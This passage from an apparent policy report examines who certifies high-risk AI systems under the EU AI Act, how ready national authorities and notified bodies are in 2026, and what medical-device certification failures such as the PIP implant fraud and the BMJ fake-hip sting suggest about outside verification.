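The Commission can move any of the seven groups to the notified-body procedure without a new law. Article 43 lets it do this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Results from seeded-error tests would be good evidence of how well internal control prevents harm. But a shortage of notified bodies could keep a use under internal control even if internal control was working very badly.

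### Biometric systems

The biometrics heading covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. A provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. So may one that has applied common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can issue where standards are lacking. The provider must go to a notified body if:

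- neither standards nor common specifications are available;
- it has not applied the standards, or has applied only part of them;
- common specifications exist but it has not applied them;
- a standard carries a restriction, in which case the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

When the European Commission proposed the 2026 amendment, it listed the lack of harmonised standards as one obstacle to applying the Act. The standard on human oversight was still a draft in August 2026. If neither the standards nor common specifications are ready when the duties begin, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body to check it. Once the standards are in place, a provider that applies them in full can check its own system instead.

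For biometrics, the oversight standard therefore sets out what providers should test and also allows them to do without an outside verifier. If its clause on testing for automation bias turned out to be loose, a provider could use an easy test and nobody outside the company would have to see it. The Commission could partly remedy this by accepting the standard but restricting that clause, because a notified body would then have to assess that part.

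Where police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will put the system into service, a market surveillance authority "shall act as a notified body", so the provider cannot choose one. For the national authorities, this is the data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

This rule applies only within the notified-body procedure. A company that has fully applied the standards could choose internal control for a face recognition system meant for the police, and no authority would examine the system before officers used it. An authority acting as the notified body lacks the incentive a private certifier might have to keep a fee-paying client. But it later enforces the rules for a product it approved, so finding that officers miss false matches could mean admitting its own mistake.

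### AI in medical devices and other products

AI in a product follows that product's own assessment procedure. Section A of the Act's Annex I now lists eleven product laws, covering goods such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system under these laws is high-risk if it is the product, or a safety component of it, and the product requires an outside conformity assessment. That assessment then also covers the Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. For a medical device, a notified body for devices examines human oversight along with the device's other safety features.

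The 2026 amendment widened what that body must check. Previously, the product route used mainly the Annex VII steps on data, testing and access to the model. It now also includes an assessment of the provider's quality management system and periodic audits after certification. Notified bodies for products may do this work before they are designated under the AI Act, as long as their existing notification included a check of certain conditions on independence and competence.

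A manufacturer doesn't have to use a notified body just because its product contains AI. For example, toy law may let a manufacturer assess a toy itself if it has applied the relevant standards. If the toy contains a high-risk AI component, the amended Article 43 preserves that option only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight.

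The paragraph is harder to apply while the AI standards are missing. One sentence lets manufacturers assess their own products "only if" they have applied those standards. Under another, manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment just because their product contains high-risk AI, if product law doesn't require one. The more natural reading is that the condition still holds, since the legislators kept it in the same paragraph. The toy maker would then need a notified body until it could apply AI standards. A manufacturer could cite the second sentence to argue the opposite.

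Even where a notified body is involved, it may not apply Article 14 as written. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and in those cases it can limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A device notified body might then judge oversight partly or wholly under device law. AI in machinery no longer follows the Article 43 route, because the amendment moved machinery to a separate list. The Commission must now write matching requirements into machinery law.

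### Assessments under the AI Office

Article 75(1e), which the amendment added, creates a further arrangement. It applies to systems under the AI Office's supervision that are high-risk and need an outside assessment under Article 43. In full, it provides that:

- the AI Office is responsible for assessing and testing these systems before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service;
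- the tests and assessments must verify that the system meets the Act's requirements and may enter the EU market;
- the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies designated under the Act, which then act on its behalf;
- the Commission may withdraw the task at once from a notified body that does not perform it adequately;
- the provider, having applied to the Commission for the assessment, bears the fees and pays the notified body's costs directly to that body.

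The provider still pays the notified body, as in the ordinary procedure, but it applies to the Commission, which assigns the work and can withdraw it. A notified body that wanted more of these assessments would have to satisfy the Commission rather than the provider, at least if the Commission makes the selection itself. The paragraph implies that it does but doesn't specify how the selection works.

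Very few systems are likely to fall under Article 75(1e). It covers only systems that the AI Office supervises and that also need an outside assessment, which Article 43 requires only for biometrics and for products. The AI Office supervises two groups of systems. The first is systems that run on a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots, where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

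For the first group, the amendment excludes AI related to products. It also excludes critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and some systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. That leaves biometric systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, such as an AI laboratory's tool for inferring emotions from video. Even these no longer qualify if the provider applies the standards and opts for internal control. In the second group, biometric functions on a very large platform could qualify. A medical device built into such a platform could also qualify in theory, because the product exclusion covers only the first group.

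The AI Office has a narrow role in arranging assessments of AI systems before they go on sale. For example, if an AI laboratory builds a hiring assistant on its own model, the Office supervises the laboratory once the assistant is on sale. But it has no assessment to arrange beforehand, because hiring systems fall under internal control, which means the provider does its own assessment.

Articles 43 and 75(1e) overlap if the laboratory sells the police a face recognition system based on its own model. Article 43 makes the data protection authority the notified body, while Article 75(1e) has the Commission entrust the assessment to a notified body. Neither article specifies which one prevails.

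### What a notified body can test

A verifier needs to see real overseers at work. No step in Annex VII requires this, although the rules on testing make it possible. Besides access to the provider's files, data and premises and, as a last resort, the model, the European Commission's text of the annex gives the notified body these tasks:

- *Quality management system.* It decides whether the provider's procedures for designing, developing and testing its systems meet the Act's requirements. For oversight, it could ask whether the provider has a procedure for testing with users.
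- *Technical documentation.* It examines the file, which smaller companies may submit on a simplified form.
- *Tests.* If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests of its own, "as appropriate". It may test certified systems again during its periodic audits.
- *Changes.* It assesses changes to the system that could affect compliance, and decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

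The tests are important for oversight because they must allow a proper assessment against all the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. A notified body could therefore insist on a seeded-error test with working nurses, and run the test itself if the provider's version was too easy. But the annex leaves this to the body's judgement, so it could also issue the certificate after only reading a description of the override function and finding it adequate.

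A test under Annex VII would also depend on the deployer's cooperation, because the annex gives the notified body rights against the provider and does not mention the deployer or the overseers. The notified body can watch the provider test its product with nurses on the provider's own premises, but it needs a hospital's consent to watch the night shift there. The review of changes is similarly limited. The provider reports changes to the system but not to a customer's staffing, so a hospital could halve the number of triage nurses without triggering a review of the certificate.

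Another draft European standard, prEN 18285, may reduce the room for judgement. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, it will set out assessment phases, checkpoints and the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. If the standard listed measured detection rates as evidence for Article 14, all notified bodies would have the same reason to demand them. If it listed only documents, a notified body that asked for more would impose costs that its competitors did not.

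### Who can reach the deployer after the sale

Market surveillance authorities get their basic powers from a 2019 regulation on products in general, in the consolidated text of the European Union (2024). Every member state must enable its authorities to:

- demand documents, data and technical information, including access to embedded software;
- carry out unannounced inspections on site;
- enter premises that a company uses for its business or profession;
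- open investigations on their own initiative;
- obtain samples of a product, under a cover identity if necessary, and reverse-engineer them;
- require corrective action, impose penalties, and restrict, withdraw or recall the product if the problem persists.

That 2019 regulation was written with manufacturers and sellers in mind, but under the AI Act its references to "economic operators" include all operators within the Act's scope, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. Deployers are covered by both the scope provisions and the definition of "operator" in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. An authority can thus use these powers against an employer, a bank or a hospital that uses the software, as well as against the company that made it.

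Article 74 adds powers specific to AI. Providers must give the authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data that the authorities need. The authorities can also obtain source code, but only if other tests and checks have proved insufficient and they need the code to assess conformity. They may carry out some inspections remotely. This would work for examining override logs, but less well for seeing how nurses cope with a full waiting room.

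None of the listed powers expressly lets an authority test the overseers, but it could use them to run much of a seeded-error test. It could obtain the software as a sample, ask for the hospital's logs, and recruit its own nurses to review rankings with planted errors. It could also visit the hospital unannounced and observe the staff. It is less clear whether it could make those staff take a test. That may depend on national law, since the EU list is only a minimum. Member states may also require a court's approval before an authority uses a power.

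The responsible authority depends on the sector. The authority for medical devices normally covers AI in those devices, and financial supervisors cover AI that banks use to provide financial services. Data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same conditions, cover AI used in law enforcement, migration and justice. Putting a sector's regulator in charge should help it judge what an overseer in that sector can reasonably notice. However, several authorities may each need the expertise to run experiments on human error.

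The European Union's 2019 regulation lets member states allow authorities to reclaim all their costs in cases of non-compliance. An authority with this power recovers the cost of a test only if it finds a breach, which gives it, if anything, a small financial reason to find fault. A notified body that depends on the provider for its next contract has a reason to avoid finding fault. Before ordering a measure, an authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can act first in urgent cases.

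The AI Office has these powers over the systems it supervises, and the European Union's amending regulation gives it others. The Office can order a company to preserve data, seal premises during an inspection, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. It can also make a company's promises binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them. It must publish these decisions and its findings of non-compliance, so a future customer could learn that a product's oversight had failed.

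However, it has no authority over most deployers, only those that are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group. To find out what happens on an ordinary customer's premises, it can ask the national authority to investigate for it.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have a narrower right under Article 77. They can obtain information and documentation kept under the Act, in machine-readable form, if they need it for their work. Since the 2026 amendment, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body investigating a hiring tool could use this right to obtain records of recruiters' decisions and look for a pattern across hundreds of applicants. Article 77 does not let the equality body enter the employer's offices, but the body keeps any powers it has under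 other laws.

### The hospital's triage system

Who checks the hospital's triage software depends first on whether it is a medical device. If it is not, it falls under essential services in Annex III, and the provider checks its own claim that nurses can catch and correct mistakes. This check doesn't require an outside body to see the evidence or anyone to visit an emergency department.

If the software is a medical device, the product route takes precedence, even though triage is also a listed use. Where device law requires a notified body, that body assesses compliance with Article 14 as part of the device assessment. It can demand a test with nurses but can't enter the hospital without permission. Where device law allows manufacturers to assess their own devices, the manufacturer also assesses compliance with Article 14. The classification depends largely on the purpose the provider states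 for its product, so the provider has some influence over who checks it. For instance, calling the software a tool for managing queues might keep it outside device law, although an authority could dispute that description.

Suppose the system is now in use, and a patient with sepsis dies after it ranked them ninth and no nurse moved them up. The provider must report any death to which an AI system contributed, even indirectly, to the authorities as a "serious incident". If the software is a medical device, the national authority for medical devices will normally handle the case. It can inspect the ward, compare the provider's file with what the nurses see on the screen, and require changes from both the provider and the hospital.

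If the software is not a device and runs on the provider's own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the provider and the national authority supervises the hospital. Suppose the national authority visits the ward and finds that the screen hides a warning about missing data, so nurses have no reason to doubt the ranking. The authority can require the hospital to act, for example by suspending use of the system. To have the screen redesigned, it must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will take up the case.

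## How ready are the EU's verifiers at the end of 2026?

Most of the verifiers the AI Act relies on are not ready. In June 2026, nine of the 27 member states had named both kinds of authority the Act requires. Since then, the European standards bodies have published one of the standards that providers and certifiers need, and at least one private certifier holds an accreditation for AI Act work. No provider has yet had to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment under the Act, so there are no certificates or refusals to examine. The evidence so far covers capacity and delay, not whether a certifier would notice that human oversight is failing, for example because nurses miss half of a system's bad rankings.

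### Why the high-risk rules start later

The amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses, such as triage and hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun.

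The European Union gave its reasons for the delay in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a regulation's articles. Standards and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late, and some governments had been slow to name the national authorities that will enforce the rules. According to the recitals, this had already made compliance more burdensome than expected, and keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs.

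The delay covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them (including Article 14) and the duties of providers and deployers. The rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies are unaffected and have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Member states have therefore been able to designate notified bodies for the past 16 months.

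Even after the new dates, many systems will not need an assessment. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the duties begin, the recitals allow it to keep selling that model without further requirements or certification until the design changes significantly. A CV-screening tool for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without any assessment of whether recruiters can oversee it. Software companies update their products often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on which updates the authorities treat as significant.

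### Which member states have named their authorities

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one notifying authority, which designates certifiers, and at least one market surveillance authority. Pinto's study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that, ten days before the deadline, 13 states had not announced any authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. The study attributes the delays to disputes between agencies over who gets which powers (as in France), slow legislation (as in Luxembourg) and politics (as in Germany, which had held an early election).

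The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, keeps a tracker of these appointments. On 17 June 2026 it showed:

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Only one named, or plans announced or before parliament (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
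| Neither named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

The fall from 13 states to six is only a rough measure of progress, because the two counts use different criteria. Pinto's study included Bulgaria among the states with a known plan because a minor party had proposed one. The tracker puts Bulgaria in the bottom row.

In July, Germany's upper house cleared the law implementing the Act, according to *KI-MIG*, a press release from the TÜV-Verband, an association of German certifiers. The law makes the Federal Network Agency the main market surveillance authority and, according to the tracker's summary of the bill, the notifying authority too. That would make Germany the tenth state with both authorities. In Austria, the Green party complained in late October that the government had still not provided the supervision the Act requires (Grüne, 2026). *KI-Strategie Österreich*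 (Januschewsky, 2026) found no market surveillance authority there as of 20 November.

Denmark may not belong in the top row. The tracker cites a Danish law, in force since August 2025, that names the Agency for Digital Government as both notifying authority and coordinating market surveillance authority. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor. Both could be right if the 2025 law does not cover the transparency rules B.T. was writing about, which had just taken effect.

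The Commission's list is shorter and records only "single points of contact", meaning the one market surveillance authority in each state that deals with the public and with other governments. It had seven entries in September 2025, according to Newswav's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*, and eight six months later, according to Marcelin (2026) in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of those eight as provisional. It also left Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta blank, although the tracker counts all four as complete, so the list understates how many states have acted. By 7 September, it still showed several states with no authority and more still awaiting final approval, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*.

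A provider can work around a missing notifying authority, because a notified body in one member state can certify products for the whole EU. The gap mainly hurts certifiers, which have to apply in the state where they are established, so a Belgian certifier had nowhere to apply in June 2026. Nobody can work around a missing market surveillance authority, because an Italian inspector has no power to enter a hospital in Vienna. If Austria still had no such authority in December 2027, nobody could use the Act's powers to check whether that hospital's nurses were correcting the triage system.

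### DEKRA's accreditation

On 10 March 2026, the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first certification body with an accreditation for biometric AI systems under the AI Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council had granted the accreditation for systems that identify people at a distance, infer emotions, or sort people into categories by physical or behavioural traits. DEKRA said it was "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems.

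Even with an accreditation, DEKRA still needed a notifying authority to designate it as a notified body. The recitals to the 2026 amendment state that only bodies designated under the Act can carry out its conformity assessments, apart from a temporary exception for product certifiers.

DEKRA was able to prove its competence before the Netherlands could designate it as a notified body. In March 2026 the country had no notifying authority that could do so. The Dutch government published a draft law in April that would make ten sectoral bodies both notifying and market surveillance authorities. The Future of Life Institute's tracker still listed it as a draft in June.

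The announcement was also marketing. DEKRA urged manufacturers to get certified before the August 2026 deadline, which the amendment later removed, and called early certification a competitive advantage. It promised that products would meet the bar for "security, reliability, and digital trust" but did not mention human oversight. The accreditation is good evidence that DEKRA wants this work and has passed an outside check of its competence, but weak evidence that it would test whether an officer using face recognition can spot a false match.

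Each body's designation will limit what it may assess. The amendment introduced three sets of codes, which cover the product laws (such as the one on medical devices), the kinds of biometric system, and the underlying AI technology. A body with codes only for emotion recognition could not certify an insulin pump. The codes should stop certifiers from assessing technology they do not understand, but none of the sets covers expertise in how people work with AI, so a certifier could hold every code it needed without having run an experiment on human error.

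The Commission lists notified bodies in a public database, NANDO. Indirect evidence suggests that few or no bodies had been designated under the AI Act by the middle of 2026. DEKRA claimed accreditation but not designation, and the medical device certifiers were complaining that legislators had let almost two years pass without enabling designation to begin.

### A temporary bridge for product certifiers

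The exception lets notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess the AI requirements, under certain conditions, before they are designated under the AI Act. According to the recitals, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. These bodies can apply for designation during or after that period.

The AI duties for products begin on 2 August 2028, about six months after the transitional arrangement ends. According to the recitals, a device certifier can use that arrangement to assess manufacturers that want to be assessed early, but will need its own AI Act designation by the time the assessments become compulsory. To avoid a gap in its powers, it would have to apply well before January 2028. Recitals are not binding, so the amended Article 43 would prevail if the two differed.

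The bridge does not cover biometric systems, because they fall under the Act's own list and not under a product law. Their duties begin in December 2027, eight months earlier than those for systems under product laws. A provider that needs a notified body for biometrics will depend entirely on new designations, except in the police, immigration and asylum cases where a public authority does the assessment.

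The amendment also tries to speed up designation. A body that certifies medical devices can submit a single application and undergo a single assessment for both device law and the AI Act, where device law provides for such a procedure. A body designated under several product laws has to apply for AI Act designation only once.

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, doubts that this will be enough. After the political agreement of May 2026, it warned that designation could start only after implementing acts at EU and national level, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the notified bodies and for them to assess every medical device that contains high-risk AI. Team-NB expects bottlenecks towards the end of the period and "a failed implementation of the AI Act" for medical devices if policy does not change.

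Team-NB has an interest in warning about shortages. Its members earn fees from these assessments, and the warning supports the case for quick, light designation, which would benefit them. The warning also blames legislators rather than Team-NB's members. But device certifiers know from experience how long designation takes, and the EU's own recitals acknowledge that the assessment framework is late. The forecast of early 2027 may be too pessimistic for some countries. Ireland and Finland, for instance, have each named their medicines regulator as one of their notifying authorities, so certifiers there can at least apply.

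National governments have apparently taken up the problem together. The European AI Board, an advisory and coordinating body with one representative per member state, met on 17 September 2026 with pre-market conformity assessment on its agenda, according to Brinsa, a commentator on AI governance. This suggests that the Board is concerned, but not that it has decided anything. The Board could still help, because its permanent subgroup for notified bodies could agree on a minimum test of human oversight.

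### One standard published

Certifiers and providers also lack most of the standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service describes the rest as still under development.

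The European Parliamentary Research Service records that this first standard has been published, but it records no citation in the Official Journal. The standard needs that citation before it gives providers a presumption of conformity. It is also of limited use for checking oversight because it covers quality management. A certifier can use it to check whether the maker of the triage system has orderly procedures for design and testing, but the standard that covers testing for automation bias was still a draft in August.

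Late standards also mean more work for certifiers. Without standards or common specifications, providers of biometric systems cannot choose internal control and need an outside assessment. For medical devices, Team-NB expects each assessment to become more complicated. This extra work would come while there are still few designated bodies.

The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on how manufacturers can fit the AI requirements into their existing risk and quality management. It must also decide by then where product law can replace parts of the Act, so device certifiers may not know which law's oversight requirements to apply until a year before the duties begin.

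### Staff and money

The best-known staffing figure for the Commission, 36, is the size of its evaluation unit. Stan (2026) reported it in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, just before the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced AI models. Other outlets have treated the number as the EU's entire enforcement staff. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), for example, describes a European inspection team of only 36 officials and reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. The unit is only one part of the AI Office, so the figure does not measure how many people could examine a high-risk system such as a hiring assistant.

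The amendment gave the AI Office more to supervise but did not set a number of staff. A recital calls on the Commission to allocate adequate people, money and equipment, including enough permanent experts, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported further complaints about the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement.

National capacity is harder to judge, because the Future of Life Institute's tracker records authorities' names and legal bases, not their headcounts or budgets. The Act requires authorities to have adequate staff, funding and infrastructure, and governments had to report on these to the Commission by August 2025. But a government can name an authority without hiring anyone. Hungary named its Minister for Enterprise Development, and Ireland gave the work to 15 existing bodies. So at most nine states,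 those in the tracker's top row, could have been ready in June, and some of them may have had little more than a legal mandate.

AI Founders predicts that such a small European team will act selectively, mostly in response to complaints. If national authorities do the same, they will struggle to find failures of human oversight, because a rejected job applicant or a patient who waited too long rarely knows that an AI system made a mistake, let alone that someone should have caught it. Those who do know need somewhere to complain. In Austria, the campaign group SOS Mitmensch was still asking in November 2026 where people could report breaches of the Act, according to Januschewsky.

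## How well have notified bodies checked medical devices?

Notified bodies have certified medical devices in Europe since the 1990s, and some of them did it badly for much of that time. One certified a manufacturer that for years filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone. When public inspectors examined notified bodies in 22 countries in 2013 and 2014, they found failings in every assessment. Stricter supervision has since closed or restricted some of the weakest. The published figures mostly cover certificates and waiting times, so it is harder to tell whether the remaining bodies catch more unsafe devices.

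### How a notified body certifies a device

Device law sorts products by risk, from class I, such as sticking plasters, to class III, such as heart valves and breast implants. Manufacturers can certify class I devices themselves but need a notified body for anything riskier. The UK's regulator for medicines and devices set out the procedure for implants in evidence to Parliament in 2012 (MHRA's *Regulation of medical implants*). Under the rules of the time, it had five steps:

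1. *Choice.* The manufacturer picks any notified body in Europe whose expertise covers the device.
2. *File review.* The body reads the technical documentation on matters such as safety, performance, sterilisation and software. It does this for every class III implant, but only for a sample of those in the class below.
3. *Factory audit.* Its assessors look at design, manufacturing, inspection, staff training and the handling of complaints.
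4. *Certificate.* The manufacturer puts the CE mark on the device and can sell it in every EU country.
5. *Surveillance.* The assessors return, normally once a year.

The manufacturer pays the notified body, compiles the evidence and does not have to make that evidence public, according to *From embodiment to evidence*, a study of patients whose metal hips failed.

The evidence behind an implant's approval could be thin. The manufacturer had to evaluate clinical data on the implant, but the data could come from published studies of similar devices. The MHRA told MPs that many implants reached the market without any new clinical investigation. Some routes to a certificate involved testing each type of device, but others relied on the manufacturer's quality control or production process, so a notified body could approve an implant without testing one.

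### What the PIP fraud hid, and what it did not

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical-grade silicone. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), a staff document on the response to the scandal, estimates that up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, including about 40,000 in the UK and 30,000 in France. The Commission had moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, but the fraud went undetected until 2010. According to the staff document, the checks missed it because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and notified bodies always announced their audits in advance.

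PIP's fraud partly explains why the checks failed. The company had told its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, that it used gel approved for medical use, so an auditor who compared the file with the legal requirements would have found nothing wrong with the gel. A company that knows the date of an audit can also hide barrels of unapproved gel beforehand.

But several signs of the problem lay outside PIP's paperwork:

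- *The gel.* When the French regulator had implants analysed in 2010, the gel did not match the design file, according to GMP Review (2012), a journal on manufacturing practice.
- *The shells.* The same tests included stretching the implants, which proved more fragile than average. False papers about the gel could not have hidden this from anyone who tried it.
- *The purchases.* A company that sells far more implants than its purchases of medical gel could fill must be using something else. The Commission recommended this comparison to notified bodies in 2013.
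- *The ruptures.* Surgeons' reports eventually showed the French regulator that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. The EU's scientific committee on health risks, SCHEER, later put the rupture rate at about 23% and thought that poor shells were the probable cause.

The notified body had a better excuse for missing the ruptures. Surgeons and manufacturers seem to have reported only a limited number of them to the authorities, and the Commission asked member states only after the scandal to make sure that incident reports reached notified bodies.

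Notified bodies' record on unannounced audits is harder to excuse, because they already had the power to carry them out. The European Commission wrote that they had never used this power, but later in the same document it wrote only that such audits did not take place "in most cases".

The French regulator's experience casts doubt on the claim that a laboratory test would have exposed PIP. A report by the regulator's successor, ANSM (2020), describes an inspection in June 2001 that found a significant number of deviations from the rules. The regulator accepted PIP's answers, and the samples it had tested complied, so it scheduled no further inspections. PIP may not yet have been using industrial gel, or the samples may not have been typical. The Commission says it is unclear which gel PIP used when. In either case, good results on a few samples reassured inspectors who did not depend on PIP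 for fees, and did so for years.

### What the joint assessments found

In February 2012 the European Commission and the member states agreed to tighten controls without waiting for a new law. One measure was to audit the notified bodies. Each audit team included staff from the national authority that had designated the body, experts from other countries and Commission inspectors. Taking part was voluntary, and the teams applied the criteria already in device law. According to a Commission web page, the teams carried out 25 assessments in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014.

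By May 2014 the teams had worked in 22 of those countries, and the European Commission reported their results:

- Every assessment found between 5 and 20 breaches of the requirements.
- In about half of the countries, between one and six of the breaches were major.
- The most common problems were weak evidence of staff qualifications, superficial review of manufacturers' clinical evaluations, and poor sampling of the files for medium-risk devices.
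- Of 22 bodies assessed in the first year, only five had carried out an unannounced audit. Fourteen of the others had reserved the right to do so, for instance in their contracts, and had never exercised it.

All the bodies had to correct their failings to keep their designation. In serious cases the authorities suspended a body or narrowed what it could assess, and sometimes also ordered it to have all its certificates re-assessed. The Commission counted one body that lost its designation completely and several others that stopped work in 2013 before an assessment was announced. Before the joint assessments began, member states had separately reviewed their own notified bodies, which led to corrections or restrictions in at least eight countries.

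Other counts of removed or suspended bodies are higher. *Notified bodies dropping like flies* (Maxwell, October 2013) used the EU's database to list four bodies with withdrawn designations (in the UK, Lithuania, Slovakia and Turkey) and one suspended Turkish body. The president of Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, told Maxwell of at least two removals, two suspensions and two voluntary withdrawals. The totals probably differ because some bodies left by choice and some lost their designation under only one of the device laws. The president also said that the database could not show partial suspensions, such as a ban on taking new clients. A hospital therefore had no public way to learn that the body that certified one of its devices was under such a restriction.

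According to Maxwell, the teams aimed for one notified body per country, with a mix of sizes and ages, so the sample was not random. Lithuania's only notified body counted as much as one of Germany's fourteen or so, and the results may overstate problems in countries with few notified bodies. Even so, major failings in half of the countries are too many to blame on a few rogue bodies. The teams audited procedures and files, but did not count how many unsafe devices the bodies had certified.

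The closest to such a count comes from one notified body whose certificates all had to be rechecked. Of 689 certificates, 45 were suspended and 18 withdrawn, according to EU Reporter's *Restoring confidence in medical devices*, which reads like a Commission announcement from June 2014. The Commission's staff document from that month confirms that authorities ordered such rechecks but does not include these numbers.

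About 9% of the certificates failed when they were re-checked. The rate for the whole sector is probably lower, because authorities ordered re-checks only where they had found serious shortcomings. A certificate can also fail because a document is missing, even if the device is safe. But neither text identifies who re-checked the certificates. If the notified body reviewed its own work, an independent check might have found more failures.

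### The fictitious hip

In 2012 undercover reporters gave notified bodies a seeded-error test, like the one given to nurses, by offering them a product they should have rejected. The BMJ, a medical journal, and The Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, invented an all-metal hip implant modelled on one recalled for safety reasons. They stated in its dossier that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

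In *Undercover action*, the BMJ's editor, Godlee (2012), wrote that the reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies and eventually submitted the dossier to one. That body was happy with the design and said it would approve the hip subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. Those conditions might have exposed a company with no factory, but they would probably not have protected patients from a real manufacturer with the same design, since a factory audit mainly checks whether the company can make the approved design reliably.

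Most of the other evidence comes from sales conversations. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), a press release from the BMJ, reports quotes of €2,750 to €50,000 for a certificate, plus charges for annual checks. The notified bodies competed on price, speed and promised success rates. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. An official at ITC, a Czech body, said it was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. EVPU, a Slovak body, offered to "cross the line" and give advice, which the rules forbid.

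The Daily Telegraph (2012) found that an agent of ITC in Seoul offered both assessment and consultancy through two companies, which an employee said had the same staff. The agent's manager said that none of its clients' applications had been rejected.

The notified bodies and their supervisors objected that discussing certification is not the same as granting it. SGS, whose Budapest office the reporters had visited, said that its technical review would have kept the hip implant from being certified, and ITC said that it had complied with the law (Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*). Hungary's health authority investigated and found that Hungarian bodies had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, because they had too little data about the device (Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding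 certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*). The authority was judging bodies in its own country, but the objection is fair, because a salesman's promise is weak evidence of what a reviewer would have decided.

The test also can't give a failure rate. Godlee writes that only one body reviewed the full dossier, and she doesn't explain in her column how the reporters chose the 14. The Daily Telegraph describes visits to Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, so the reporters may have gone where they expected lax standards.

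The test shows that at least one notified body was prepared to accept a dangerous design. This matters more than it would if the state assigned the certifier, because a manufacturer could choose any notified body, and that body's certificate allowed it to sell throughout the EU. The average quality of notified bodies was therefore irrelevant for a manufacturer willing to shop around. A committee of MPs reported evidence that manufacturers were already seeking approval in the member states with the least stringent regimes (UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012)).

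### Fewer bodies and longer waits

In September 2013, a new EU implementing regulation required a joint assessment before a member state could designate a notified body or renew its designation. Member states also had to withdraw the designation if the body stopped meeting the requirements. The regulation also clarified what staff had to know. By April 2014, teams had completed five compulsory assessments, one of which ended in the rejection of a new applicant.

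On the same day, the Commission recommended that notified bodies make random unannounced visits to factories, check samples from production, compare raw materials with finished goods where substitution was a risk, and rotate their auditors. These measures were aimed at the weaknesses that PIP had exposed.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 replaced the earlier directives, and every notified body had to apply for designation again. MedTech Europe (2018), the manufacturers' association, counted 87 bodies in 2012 and 59 in 2018, and expected each new designation to take 18 months on average. By February 2020 only 11 had been authorised under the new regulation, according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, a paper on medical software. The number rose to 43 by February 2024. A survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) covered 53, including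 any that assess only in vitro diagnostics such as blood tests.

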